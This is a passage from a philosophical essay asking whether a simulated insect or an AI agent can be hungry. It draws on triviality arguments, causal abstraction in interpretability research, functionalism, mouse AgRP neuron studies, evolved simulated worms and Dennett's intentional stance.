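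Tomasik recognises this problem. Weighting by simplicity favours very simple computations, and it also gives high weight to contrived maps of short runs, since four ticks need only four labels. A map that matched the clock to an insect's whole life would need a new entry each time food turned up unexpectedly, while the rule "hungry when arousal is above 0.4" would stay the same length. Tomasik also considers weighting interpretations by how well they predict the physical details. With enough data, however, the laws of physics might score best, and they describe every particle without any reference to hunger. A useful measure would have to avoid favouring either trivial interpretations or the laws of physics, and Tomasik regards the choice of weights as an ethical judgement.

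The length of a map also depends on the language it is written in. If a language had a single word for "tick 2 on map A", the clock's hunger would be very easy to describe. The philosopher Pruss suggests that the most promising way to restrict the maps is to require a short description in a fundamental language, whose basic terms match the basic structure of the world. But Pruss gives two reasons to doubt that this can save a computational theory of mind. First, any cut-off for "short" looks arbitrary. Second, the rule conflicts with the idea that different materials can support the same mind. In a world just like ours down to its atoms, but with many complicated layers of physics beneath them, the map from fundamental physics to a brain would be much longer, so people there might not count as thinking even though they would behave exactly as we do.

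The same difficulty arises for the simulated insect in our world. A map from electrons to its arousal neuron has to pass through the chip, the operating system and the program, which could make the map too long even though the circuit regulates feeding well. The map could start from the program's variables instead, much as a commenter on Pruss's post proposed starting from electrons in both worlds. Pruss replied that any starting point above the fundamental level is ad hoc. But someone studying how the insect feeds has a reason to start from the variables, because changing them one at a time shows how its feeding works.

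### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study trained networks have made that reason precise with the theory of causal abstraction. They start with a network, L, and a simpler model, H, that is meant to describe what the network does. One map, τ, translates the network's states into the model's states. Another, ω, translates each intervention i on the network into an intervention on the model. Geiger and colleagues state the requirement as

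τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

We can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result into the model's terms. We must get the same result if we instead translate the intervention, make it on the model and let the model run.

We can try this on a resting insect that smells food. The model has three yes-or-no variables. "Depleted" causes "hungry", and "hungry" causes "searching". The map counts the insect as depleted when E is below 0.5, as hungry when arousal is above 0.4, and as searching when the search command neuron fires. At E = 0.30, all three are "yes". If we force the energy sensor to 0.95, arousal drops to 0 and the search neuron stops firing, so the map gives "no" for all three. This matches the model, where setting "depleted" to "no" makes the other two "no". If we leave the sensor at 0.95 and force arousal to 0.60, the insect searches. This also matches the model, where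 setting "hungry" to "yes" makes the insect search even when it isn't depleted.

The clock passes part of this test. Moving its hand from tick 1 to tick 2 makes it "hungry" on map A, and at the next tick it is "eating", as it should be. But no change to the clock corresponds to taking away the food.

In trained networks, a variable such as energy is often spread across several neurons. Suppose that the sum of two neurons' activations tracks energy and their difference tracks smell. Activations of 0.7 and 0.3 then mean an energy of 1.0 and a smell of 0.4. To lower energy without changing smell, a researcher has to lower both neurons equally, say to 0.5 and 0.1. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a translation, which replaces the network's variables with an equivalent set, such as the sum and the difference. On their account, a system implements a computation if, after some permitted translation,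 its variables can be grouped so that interventions on the groups match interventions on the model. Whether a system meets this definition therefore depends on which translations are permitted.

Even if two models agree under every corresponding intervention, that agreement may not show where in the network each of the simpler model's variables is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that more than one map can connect the same two models. Two teams could therefore agree that an agent's network contains a hunger variable but disagree about which activations make it up.

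### Finding an algorithm in a random network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction becomes trivial if every translation is permitted. Their theorem covers layered networks and algorithms without loops, and the interventions are limited to values that some input could produce. Any such algorithm can then be mapped onto any such network under five assumptions:

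1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. Each layer can be put into a state that leads to any desired output.
4. The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second assumption has the same effect as the clock's paper strip. If every layer keeps a full record of the input, a powerful enough map can use that record to compute what the algorithm would do and set activations that lead to the right output. The theorem doesn't directly cover Beer and Chiel's insect, whose circuit has feedback loops and whose arousal neuron loses information about what caused its activity.

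Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They gave a simple task to Pythia, a family of language models. If a sentence says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. To test a map, the researchers ran the model on one sentence and copied the part of the activations that supposedly held this variable. They then put that part into the model while it processed another sentence and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted.

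With a flexible map, the answers matched the algorithm 100% of the time in models with random weights, which had learned nothing and could not do the task. The maps were neural networks of up to eight layers. In the largest model, which began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly before and throughout training. Maps of one or two layers reached perfect scores later in training. Linear maps, which can only take weighted sums of activations, came close to perfect scores only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

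Geiger and colleagues describe such maps as strikingly difficult to learn, but that was true of only one of the four algorithms in the main experiments. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even in that case the map wasn't powerful enough. However, one map failed when the researchers tested it on sentences with names that weren't used to fit it. It had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable.

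Suppose a team fits a flexible map to a foraging agent and reports that swapping its "hunger variable" between two runs changes the agent's behaviour as predicted. This could reveal something about the agent, or the map could have learned to produce the right behaviour by itself. The team should fit the same kind of map to an agent with random weights. If the swap works equally well there, the original result is not evidence that training produced hunger. The team should also test the map with foods and surroundings not used to fit it. This concern applies less to the emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude, because the researchers did not fit a flexible network to make steering work.

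### Is a preference for simple maps just another choice?

Sutter and colleagues call the choice of maps a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in other ways. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a non-linear form. Allowing any map, however, lets researchers find any variable they look for. Sutter and colleagues feel that the linear results are more informative about the models, but admit that they can't justify this formally. Linear maps may also have learned part of the task, since they sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

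Chalmers was wary of a similar shortcut in 1996. He refused to dismiss Putnam's state "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" as unnatural, because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule it out.

Geiger and colleagues respond that a network can implement an algorithm even if the map between them is very contorted, since the map does give a researcher control over the network. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. People usually want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child uses a general method of comparison to tell whether two faces have the same expression, the child should also be able to tell whether two arrows point the same way. A contorted map gives little reason to expect a network's success to carry over like this. By this standard, one could grant that a random network "implements" hunger and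 still learn nothing about what the agent will do next.

This still depends partly on the observer, because what counts as a good explanation depends partly on what someone wants to know, but the observer doesn't decide whether the predictions come true. The creature's circuit can also limit which maps are reasonable. Researchers often favour linear maps because later parts of a network can easily use information that can be read out linearly. In the insect, the search command neuron responds when arousal is high enough, so "hungry when arousal is above 0.4" describes a distinction the circuit makes. If an analyst needs an eight-layer network to find hunger in an agent, and the agent's next layer couldn't extract it, only the analyst can use that distinction.

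This standard doesn't settle every case, because it sets no exact limit on how much computation a map may do. A network with many layers might extract something that no linear map would find, so researchers will have to judge where to stop. Those judgements matter for borderline cases, but the clock isn't a borderline case, because it goes from tick 2 to tick 3 whether or not there is any food, however we describe it.

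## What makes a state hunger, according to functionalism?

The clock doesn't respond to food or fuel, but many things that do are not hungry, so a functionalist has to explain which causes and effects make a state hunger. Hilary Putnam gave one of the best-known arguments for functionalism, with hunger as one of his examples, two decades before he used the rock to attack it.

### Hungry mammals and hungry octopuses

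In *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967), Putnam argued against the theory that every kind of mental state is a physical and chemical state of the brain. On that theory, all hungry animals must share a brain state that animals are in only when they are hungry. Mammals and octopuses have very different brains. Putnam allowed that evolution might still have produced the same physical state for hunger in both, since it produced eyes with almost the same structure from different kinds of cells. But the theory requires such a match for every mental state, so it is false if even one word for a mental state, such as "hungry", applies to both animals when their physical states differ. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is such a word. A defender could count "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as one state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

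Recent work on simpler animals mostly supports Putnam's guess. Hungry roundworms are better at learning about smells that go with a lack of food, and *Hungry for Knowledge* traces this effect to a circuit that uses the chemical octopamine. In fruit flies, starvation strengthens the memory of an electric shock. *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila* shows that this effect disappears when researchers block any of three links in a different circuit. However, each study covers only one effect of hunger, and there is some physical overlap between species, since flies and mice both use dopamine in part of the process.

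According to Putnam, hungry animals share a pattern of causes and effects. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it seemed to be trying to drink and drinking satisfied it, so any animal we call thirsty will at least seem to have roughly the right organisation. Putnam described such organisation with a machine table, which lists what a system does and which state it enters next for every combination of state and input. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, gives the example of a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

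| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Give nothing, go to state 2 | Give a Coke, go to state 1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Give a Coke, stay in state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

The table doesn't specify what the two states are made of. A crude functionalist might call state 1 wanting a dime and state 2 wanting a nickel, though Block adds that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine wants anything. Putnam had much larger tables in mind, with probabilities instead of fixed transitions. For pain, he also required something like an order of preferences and an ability to learn from experience.

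### Defining hunger without the word

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) shows how to write such a definition in ordinary terms. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, and describes what each did. The guests know nothing about X except what the story contains. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

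Lewis treats mental words like the detective's letters. We collect the things everybody knows about how mental states relate to one another, to what happens to a creature and to what it does. For hunger, a short list might be:

1. Going without food tends to make a creature hungry.
2. Hunger tends to make it look for food and eat what it finds.
3. Eating enough ends hunger.
4. A hungry creature that believes there is food in some place tends to go there.
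5. A hungry creature tends to repeat whatever led it to food.
6. Hunger and fear compete, so a hungry creature takes more risks for food and a frightened one eats less.

The fourth item is there because behaviour alone can't define a desire. A starving animal may leave a box of food shut because it doesn't know what is inside. According to *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020), the core of the common-sense picture of the mind is that beliefs and desires interact to produce actions.

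The next step is to replace each mental word with a variable. Let F₁ stand for hunger, F₂ for the belief about where food is, and F₃ for fear. If T is the whole theory, I the inputs (such as a lack of food or the sight of a predator) and O the outputs (such as searching and eating), then

x is hungry if and only if ∃F₁ ∃F₂ ∃F₃ [T(F₁, F₂, F₃; I, O) and x is in F₁].

A creature is hungry if it has three states that fit the theory and is now in the first. Going without food tends to cause the first state, which makes the creature search and eat. Signs of food in a place cause the second, which makes the creature go there if it is also in the first. Signs of danger cause the third, which competes with the first. The definition doesn't use the words "hunger", "belief" or "fear".

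If hunger is whatever state occupies a particular role, scientists can find out which state that is. If a certain neural state occupies the role in mice, that state is hunger in mice. Lewis accepts that a different state might occupy it in octopuses. Putnam would say the two animals share one functional state. On either view, a simulated agent can be hungry.

Since some common beliefs about the mind may be wrong, Lewis requires only that most of them be true. With six items, "most" means at least four. 22 combinations meet this requirement (15 with exactly four items, 6 with five and 1 with all six).

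### The insect's score on the common-sense role

| The role requires | Does Beer and Chiel's insect meet it? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of food causes the state | Yes: arousal rises as energy falls | Nothing |
| The state causes searching and eating | Yes | Nothing |
| Eating ends it | Yes, at about 99% full | Nothing |
| It works together with beliefs about where food is | No: the insect follows only the smell it senses now | A memory of places |
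| The creature repeats what led to food | No: its connections never change with experience | A way to learn |
| It competes with other drives | No: wall following can interrupt a search, but no rival need opposes it | A second drive, such as fear |

The insect scores three out of six, which isn't most of the items. But if we split the second item into "makes it look for food" and "makes it eat", it scores four out of seven, which is most of them, even though the insect hasn't changed.

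Lewis has two ways to avoid deciding the matter by counting. Some items can be essential to hunger, so that no state lacking them is hunger. A theory with a few mistakes can also have a "near-realization", a set of states that comes close enough to fitting it. Without this second allowance, nothing in the insect could be hunger if nothing in it occupied the roles of belief and fear, because Lewis defines all the mental words together.

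A memory would have to guide behavior as well as store a location. An insect that remembers a food patch should walk there when it is hungry and can't smell food. If someone has since removed the patch, the insect should still go, acting on something like a false belief. The animals in the game *Creatures* already have other drives and learn from reward, so they would do better than the insect on the last two items.

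### Hunger in mice

The second version of functionalism, which Block calls "Psychofunctionalism", relies on science to specify the role. A common-sense definition can mention only things that people ordinarily know about, such as food and movements, but a scientific one can include signals inside the body that researchers had to discover.

In mice, the best-studied signals come from AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) summarise the basic findings in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*. Hormones that reflect the body's reserves regulate these neurons, and fasting makes them much more active. Stimulating the neurons makes well-fed mice eat voraciously, and silencing them makes mice stop eating.

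In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley and colleagues (2015) studied how this activity motivates mice. Mice avoided having the neurons activated, and came to prefer flavours and places that were paired with silencing them. Signs of food also quickly reduced the neurons' activity. Betley and colleagues concluded that the activity is aversive, meaning that mice act to avoid it, and that its fall teaches them which cues lead to food.

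The AgRP neurons often go quiet before the mouse has taken a bite, so if their activity were hunger, a starving mouse would stop being hungry when it saw food. Chen and colleagues therefore stimulated the neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then stopped and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount eaten from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and waiting half an hour to offer food reduced the effect only modestly. The signal seems to build up in other cells, which keep the mouse motivated after the AgRP neurons have gone quiet. Beer and Chiel likewise found that no single neuron in their insect was hunger.

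Stimulating thirst neurons in mice for an hour before offering water had no effect on later drinking. So hunger and thirst in mice differ in how they work, as well as in what the animal swallows. The simulated insect has only one need, so its circuit could be described as either hunger or thirst.

Chen and colleagues also found that mice would press a lever to switch on their own AgRP neurons, which is surprising if the activity is aversive. Only mice that had learned to use the lever with food available did this. The review *Obesity* suggests that the activity may be rewarding when there is food and aversive when there isn't. But mice trained with food kept pressing after Chen and colleagues took it away, so past experience matters too.

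Later studies add detail to the role. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* reports that AgRP activity increases the dopamine response to food, but not to a non-food object or a drug reward. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, activating AgRP neurons in five well-fed mice raised their rate of correct responses on food trials from about 22% to 65%. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* reports that AgRP activity also lowers anxiety and makes mice take more risks.

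The drive is for more than energy. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (Cassano, Barrile and colleagues, 2025) reports that underfed mice drank more saccharin, a sweetener without calories, than well-fed mice did. Silencing the underfed mice's AgRP neurons reduced this effect, and activating these neurons in well-fed mice made them drink more.

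Later research has also cast doubt on whether mice need the AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus to eat normally. The review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that adult mice starve if researchers destroy these neurons. But *Hypothalamic GABAergic neurons* describes a later experiment in which adult mice lost nearly all of them and still ate normally and kept their weight, although their eating rebounded less after a fast. AgRP cells in the hindbrain may be able to serve some of the same functions. *Identification of AgRP cells in the murine hindbrain that drive feeding* found that activating these cells made mice overeat even when they had no AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus. A scientific definition of hunger should therefore describe what the state does and leave open which cells produce it.

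### The insect's score on the scientific role

| In mice | In the insect | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| An energy deficit raises the signal | Yes | Nothing |
| Hungry animals work harder for food | Partly: it searches, but never has to decide how much effort food is worth | Tasks with a cost and a way to weigh it |
| The drive outlasts the signal, even without food | No | A slow store that builds up while the signal lasts |
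| Food becomes more rewarding | No | A reward signal that hunger strengthens |
| The signal is aversive and its fall teaches | No | A learning rule tied to the deficit |
| Anxiety falls and risk-taking rises | No | A fear state that hunger can weaken |

The third row is fair even though the insect's arousal stays high during a meal as its energy sensor recovers, because that persistence depends on biting. Suppose we repeat Chen's experiment and force a full insect's energy sensor to read "empty" for an hour with no food present. When we release the sensor, it returns to a high reading, arousal drops to zero and the insect ignores any food we offer. Chen and colleagues ruled out this kind of feedback in mice by showing that the effect persisted through half an hour without food.

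Adding the missing parts is difficult because they have to work together to fill the role of hunger. A simple copy of Betley's teaching signal would be a learning rule that rewards the insect whenever its arousal falls. In the earlier invented example, the first few bites raise a fasting insect's arousal from 0.50 to 0.83, so this rule would give a punishment of 0.33 and teach the insect to avoid food. A rule that rewards increases in the energy sensor's reading would work better, because the same bites raise that reading from 0.40 to 0.42, which gives a small reward.

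### What the choice of words cannot change

None of these scores depends on what anyone calls the insect's states, just as Plum would still be guilty if Lewis's detective had called the conspirators P, Q and R.

Functionalists mainly answer the language-dependence argument by denying its fourth premise. They hold that the creature's causal organisation, and not just the observer's purpose, makes one interpretation more correct than another. English speakers chose which role the word "hunger" names, but their choice doesn't determine whether a given creature has a state that fills that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls descriptions of a state by its role "topic-neutral", because they put no logical restriction on what kind of thing the state is. Putnam pointed out that even a body with a soul could fit a machine table.

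But someone still has to write the functional definition of hunger. *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) argues that functional similarity is a matter of degree, because we can describe what a system does in coarse or fine detail. An artificial copy of a brain that takes a millisecond longer over some step does something slightly different. Godfrey-Smith therefore doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in different hardware makes sense.

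Hunger has the same problem. The description "takes in what it lacks until it has enough" fits a mouse, the insect and a toilet cistern. "Searches when depleted and eats until nearly full" excludes the cistern. If we add that the drive must last half an hour without food or any further signal, we exclude the insect too. We could keep adding detail until the description fits only the mice in Chen's laboratory. We can establish which creatures fit each description, but those facts alone don't determine which description should be called "hunger".

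### Too loose or too strict

Block argues that functionalists can't find a good level of description because every version of functionalism is either "liberal", attributing minds to things that lack them, or "chauvinist", denying minds to things that have them.

Block illustrates the problem with a loosely defined role using a theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A simple machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two suitable inner states would fit this definition without being in pain. Block also imagines a human-looking body with a crowd of little men in its head, each following one line of a machine table that describes you. To rule out swarms of bees, Putnam's theory of pain includes a clause under which a system can't feel pain if its parts could separately feel pain. That clause would also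 exclude the body with the little men, but not the same body with simple switches in their place.

A strict role, by contrast, excludes too much. Block imagines Martians who read our novels and trade with us but whose minds work on quite different principles. A definition drawn from human psychology would imply that they have no beliefs or desires, which Block calls "crude human chauvinism". Real animals raise the same problem for hunger. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, a meal ends mainly because the gut is stretched, so a role that requires restored energy to end hunger would exclude it. A role that requires a full rebound after fasting would exclude the mice that ate normally without AgRP neurons.

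Functionalists also disagree about how much a creature's internal workings matter. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a body run by a huge set of spreadsheets. At each moment, a computer looks up the body's sensory state, finds the movement listed beside it and opens whichever sheet comes next. The body behaves exactly as it did with its brain. Most functionalists would deny or doubt that the spreadsheets have a mind, because their internal workings are wrong. Pelczar defends the view that only the relation between inputs and outputs matters. On that view, a similar workbook controlling the insect's body would have whatever cognitive states the original circuit has. The six-part definition is stricter, since it requires separate states with their own causes and effects.

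Inputs and outputs are also hard to define. If we define them as nerve signals, no machine can have mental states, and defining outputs as movements of arms and legs rules out snakes. If we call them only "input 1" and "output 1", almost anything can qualify. Block imagines a wealthy sheik who manipulates Bolivia's finances until they have the same organisation as the sheik's own mind, with money flowing in and out in place of sensations and movements. Block takes it as given that "the economy of Bolivia could not have mental states". Block also describes a badly burned person who communicates in Morse code through changes in brain waves. Such a person could be hungry and ask for food without moving, so no list of body movements will cover every case.

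### How functionalists can reply

A functionalist can define hunger's inputs and outputs without naming limbs or nerves. The input could be the depletion of something the creature uses up in staying active, and the output could be whatever normally leads it to take in more. The word "normally" allows for the burned patient and for mice that drink saccharin. Bolivia's economy would not qualify if the sheik uses arbitrary financial quantities as inputs and outputs, but a robot vacuum cleaner would, so the definition also needs requirements for what happens inside, such as learning and competition between drives. It also leaves open whether a number in a program can count as something a creature uses up.

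Block suggests a solution, a "universal psychology" that would look for laws covering all creatures with minds. Researchers would start with the animals that people already call hungry and keep the parts of the role that recur. In the worm, fly and mouse studies, hunger changes what the animals learn, so an effect on learning may be one such part. If that holds widely, the effect belongs in the definition, and the insect isn't hungry without it. Three species are a small sample, though, and Block thinks the result would depend partly on which creatures we studied first. Some creatures' status would remain indeterminate.

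A functionalist can also treat hunger as a matter of degree. Lewis's near-realizations come in degrees, and Putnam expected different species to match only "within wide and ill defined limits". The essay on the Reducing Suffering website distinguishes exact matching, which requires the same algorithm as a known example, from fuzzy matching, which looks for general features such as memory, planning and avoidance. Tomasik prefers fuzzy matching with no restriction on inputs and outputs.

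Grading still depends on the observer's choices, but it shows where they matter. On the common-sense list, a cistern meets at most the first and third items, since it never looks for anything. The insect meets the first three, and a mouse plausibly meets all six. As long as every item counts for something, the cistern comes out least hungry and the mouse most, whatever the exact weights.

Changing the weights can change the order when each of two creatures has something the other lacks. A descendant of the animals in *Creatures* might have a hunger chemical that no longer responds to a lack of food, but still seek food, stop when the chemical is gone, learn from eating and have other drives. With equal weights, it scores 4/6 and the insect 3/6. If the first three items count three times as much as the others, it scores 8/12 and the insect 9/12. Two observers who weight the items differently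 could therefore disagree about which creature is closer to being hungry, even if they agree about every neuron and chemical in both.

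## Is the label a discovery, a predictive tool or a projection?

Someone who calls a simulated creature hungry may be reporting a discovery about it, using the word mainly as a tool for predicting what it will do next, or projecting hunger onto it. Simulations and experiments lend some support to each view.

### Worms that need a memory

In *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin make a strong case that the label is a discovery. They argue that internal representations (states that stand for something) best explain even the simplest intelligent behaviour. Their opponents include Randall Beer, who helped build the simulated insect described earlier. He argued that such behaviour is possible without representation.

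They chose the problem of swimming towards the source of a chemical. A creature with a sensor on each side can compare the two readings and turn towards the stronger one, but a creature with only one sensor can't. The roundworm *C. elegans* has four chemical sensors but seems to navigate as if it had one. It can navigate without the two in its tail, and the two in its head are too close together to give usefully different readings.

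Suppose the worm's single sensor reads 0.50. If it read 0.40 a moment ago, the worm is heading the right way, but if it read 0.60, the worm should turn. A feed-forward network, in which signals travel only from the sensor towards the muscles, receives 0.50 in both cases, so it must respond the same way. A recurrent network can compare the two readings because its earlier activity feeds back into it.

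Ferrée and Lockery had already trained a five-neuron recurrent network to steer a simulated worm, and worked out a formula for what it did:

turning rate = b + a₀C + a₁(dC/dt) + a₂(d²C/dt²) + …

Here C is the concentration of the chemical, dC/dt is how fast it is changing, and b is a constant tendency to turn. With only the first two terms, the worm circled its starting point. With the dC/dt term as well, it found its way to the source. Mandik and colleagues objected that the formula shows that the network uses the rate of change, but not how the network obtains it. They suggested that the recurrent connections serve as a memory.

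To test this, they evolved worms in Framsticks, a program for simulating virtual creatures. They fixed the bodies and the wiring by hand and let mutation change only the strengths of the connections. Each worm's score was the distance it covered in its lifetime, so worms scored higher if they swam fast and found food, which refilled their energy store and kept them alive. Each worm's steering network was either recurrent with a sensor, recurrent without one, or feed-forward with a sensor. Four populations with each kind of network evolved for 240 million steps of the program.

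The worms without a sensor evolved to swim fast and ate only what they bumped into. The recurrent worms with a sensor swam towards food, stayed near it and lived longer. The feed-forward worms gained nothing from their sensor. Mandik and colleagues conclude that the sensor's activity represents the present concentration and the recurrent signal represents the past one. They regard these as "states of creatures that would be there independently of our speaking of them". The worms' performance partly supports this view, because the feed-forward worms failed to find food regardless of how anyone described their networks.

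The evidence for the memory is indirect, however. The experiment compared whole types of network, and recurrent connections can do more than store a past reading. A more direct test would be to change the recurrent signal in a swimming worm so that it acts as if the past concentration had been higher.

More seriously, these states represent chemical levels, not hunger. The steering network had no input for the worm's energy level, so a worm with a full store would presumably swim towards food just as one with an empty store would. The experiment therefore doesn't support calling a worm hungry because it approaches food. Beer and Chiel's insect is a better example for the discovery view, because its energy level does change how it responds to food.

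Mandik and colleagues also require a structural match between the states of the network and those of the world. For example, sensor activity rises with concentration. But concentration also rises as the worm gets closer to food and to its next meal. Sensor activity therefore matches all three, and the match alone doesn't show which of them it represents.

### What a state was selected to do

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argue that what a signal represents depends on its history. According to Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the function of a trait is whatever its earlier copies did that explains why the trait survived. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but they survived because they pump. A signal represents whatever had to be true for it to help the parts of the animal that use it. A frog will snap at any small, dark, moving thing,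 but snapping helped its ancestors only when the thing was food. On this account, the signal that makes the frog snap means food, and it is wrong when the thing is a pellet.

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) also says that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. But Dretske argues that the beliefs that explain an individual's behaviour get this function from learning during that individual's life. Through learning, an internal state comes to control a movement because of what the state indicates.

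In Floreano and Mondada's experiment, robots that reached the charger in time left more copies of their controllers. If the neuron v_h4 helped because it became more active when the battery was low, then selection favoured it for indicating a low battery, and the neuron would be in error if it responded that way to a full one. This standard of error comes from the robot's ancestry, so it partly answers the objection that observers project a task onto the creature.

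Selection inside a program seems to be real selection even when the experimenters decide what earns a high score. Dog breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and they have still selected for pointing and herding. In the simulation of altruistic feeding described at the start, nobody scored the agents, and those that gathered enough energy reproduced. In both simulations, a computer copied real sets of numbers with small changes, and some sets lasted because of what they made a creature do. Millikan's definition seems to require only this.

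Defining function by selection history raises another problem. If a random number generator happened to give one of the first robots exactly the weights that evolution later produced, the two robots would behave identically, but v_h4 would have a selected function only in the later one. Beer and Chiel's insect has no selection history, so these accounts offer little support for the claim that its hunger is independent of its designers.

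*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) points out that people attributed thoughts and wants to animals for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. Bennett holds that such attributions depend on how an animal behaves, or would behave, in various surroundings, not on how it came to be that way. A defender of selection could reply that people also recognised water long before chemists knew what it was made of. But water's composition explains how it behaves now, whereas the two identical robots behave the same way now despite their different histories. History does provide a standard for when a state is in error, so accounts based on selection are more useful for deciding what a state represents than whether a creature is hungry.

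### McCarthy's conditions

The computer scientist John McCarthy argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to apply a mental word to a machine when the word expresses the same information about the machine as it does about a person. He considers it useful to do so when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behavior, or repair or improve it.

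McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat, to which he ascribes three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. We can understand a single thermostat without these beliefs, but the same three describe all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in different ways.

"Hungry" is a useful description of the simulated insect. Whether it is legitimate depends on how much information people expect from the word. If Anna is hungry, she has probably gone without food for a while, she will eat if someone offers her lunch, and she may already be thinking about lunch. Only the first two have a counterpart in the insect. McCarthy prefers to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and refuses to discuss objections that a machine must "also" do something else before it can have any. By that policy, the insect could be hungry without being able to think, provided that people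 don't take "hungry" to imply thinking about food.

According to McCarthy, the beliefs ascribed to a machine should change in a reasonable way as its state changes and be fairly consistent, and the machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets of ascriptions explain the same behaviour, McCarthy chooses the one with fewer beliefs, so a stone that does nothing gets none. By the same rule, the clock in the triviality argument would not count as hungry, because its ticking already explains everything that calling it "hungry" at tick 2 would explain.

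Describing a machine in terms of beliefs and goals can also help someone find a fault in it. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, one possibility was that the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there. Another was that the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. The actual cause was that a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. A programmer whose simulated insect ignores food could consider similar explanations. If the insect is full, its energy sensor should read high. If it hasn't detected the food, the fault may be in its antennae or the sensors on its mouth. If it is trying to bite but can't, the fault is between the command neuron and the mouth.

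### How a pattern can be real

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the predictive view furthest. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting behaviour, called "stances". From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it was set for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. "It wants food and has noticed some on the left, so it will turn left" is a prediction from the intentional stance.

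This could mean that far too many things have minds. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but we already knew it would, so the beliefs and desires don't help us predict anything. Likewise, calling a rock full doesn't help us predict that it will ignore food.

The intentional stance is more helpful with the insect. To predict exactly what its 78 neurons will do over 1,000 steps, someone would have to calculate 78,000 new neuron states and up to 156,000 signals between neurons, while tracking the body, the walls and the smells. Someone who knows only that the insect is hungry and can smell food would predict that it will reach the food and eat. That prediction could fail if a wall were in the way, but it also applies if the insect starts from the other side of the patch or takes its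 first step with a different leg. Someone using the exact method would have to redo the calculation for each of these changes.

Even someone with unlimited powers of calculation may need the word "hungry". Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from physics, including exactly how a stockbroker's finger will move when dialling to order 500 General Motors shares. He argues that they would still miss something if they didn't see that many other movements, or another person's voice, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett says we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective matter.

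Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact account, in which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, listing a rectangle of 900 black or white dots one at a time takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, it is shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. If there are too many stray dots, this saves nothing. Creatures with other senses or interests might easily notice patterns that we overlook.

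We can try this on the insect with invented numbers. An observer puts food to its mouth 1,000 times and records whether it bites. Between these trials, the observer releases the smell of food on one side of the insect 1,000 times and records whether it turns towards the smell. Listing every result takes 2,000 bits.

| Part of the shorter description | Bits |
|---|---|
| The rule that a hungry insect bites and turns, and otherwise does neither | 200 |
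| The 20 times when it became hungry or stopped being hungry, at 10 bits each | 200 |
| The 60 results that break the rule, at 11 bits each | 660 |
| Total | 1,060 |

The label cuts the description almost in half. If the observer had chosen the "hungry" periods by tossing a coin, about 1,000 results would break the rule, and listing them would take about 11,000 bits. So although the observer chose the word "hungry", it shortens the description only when applied to the right periods.

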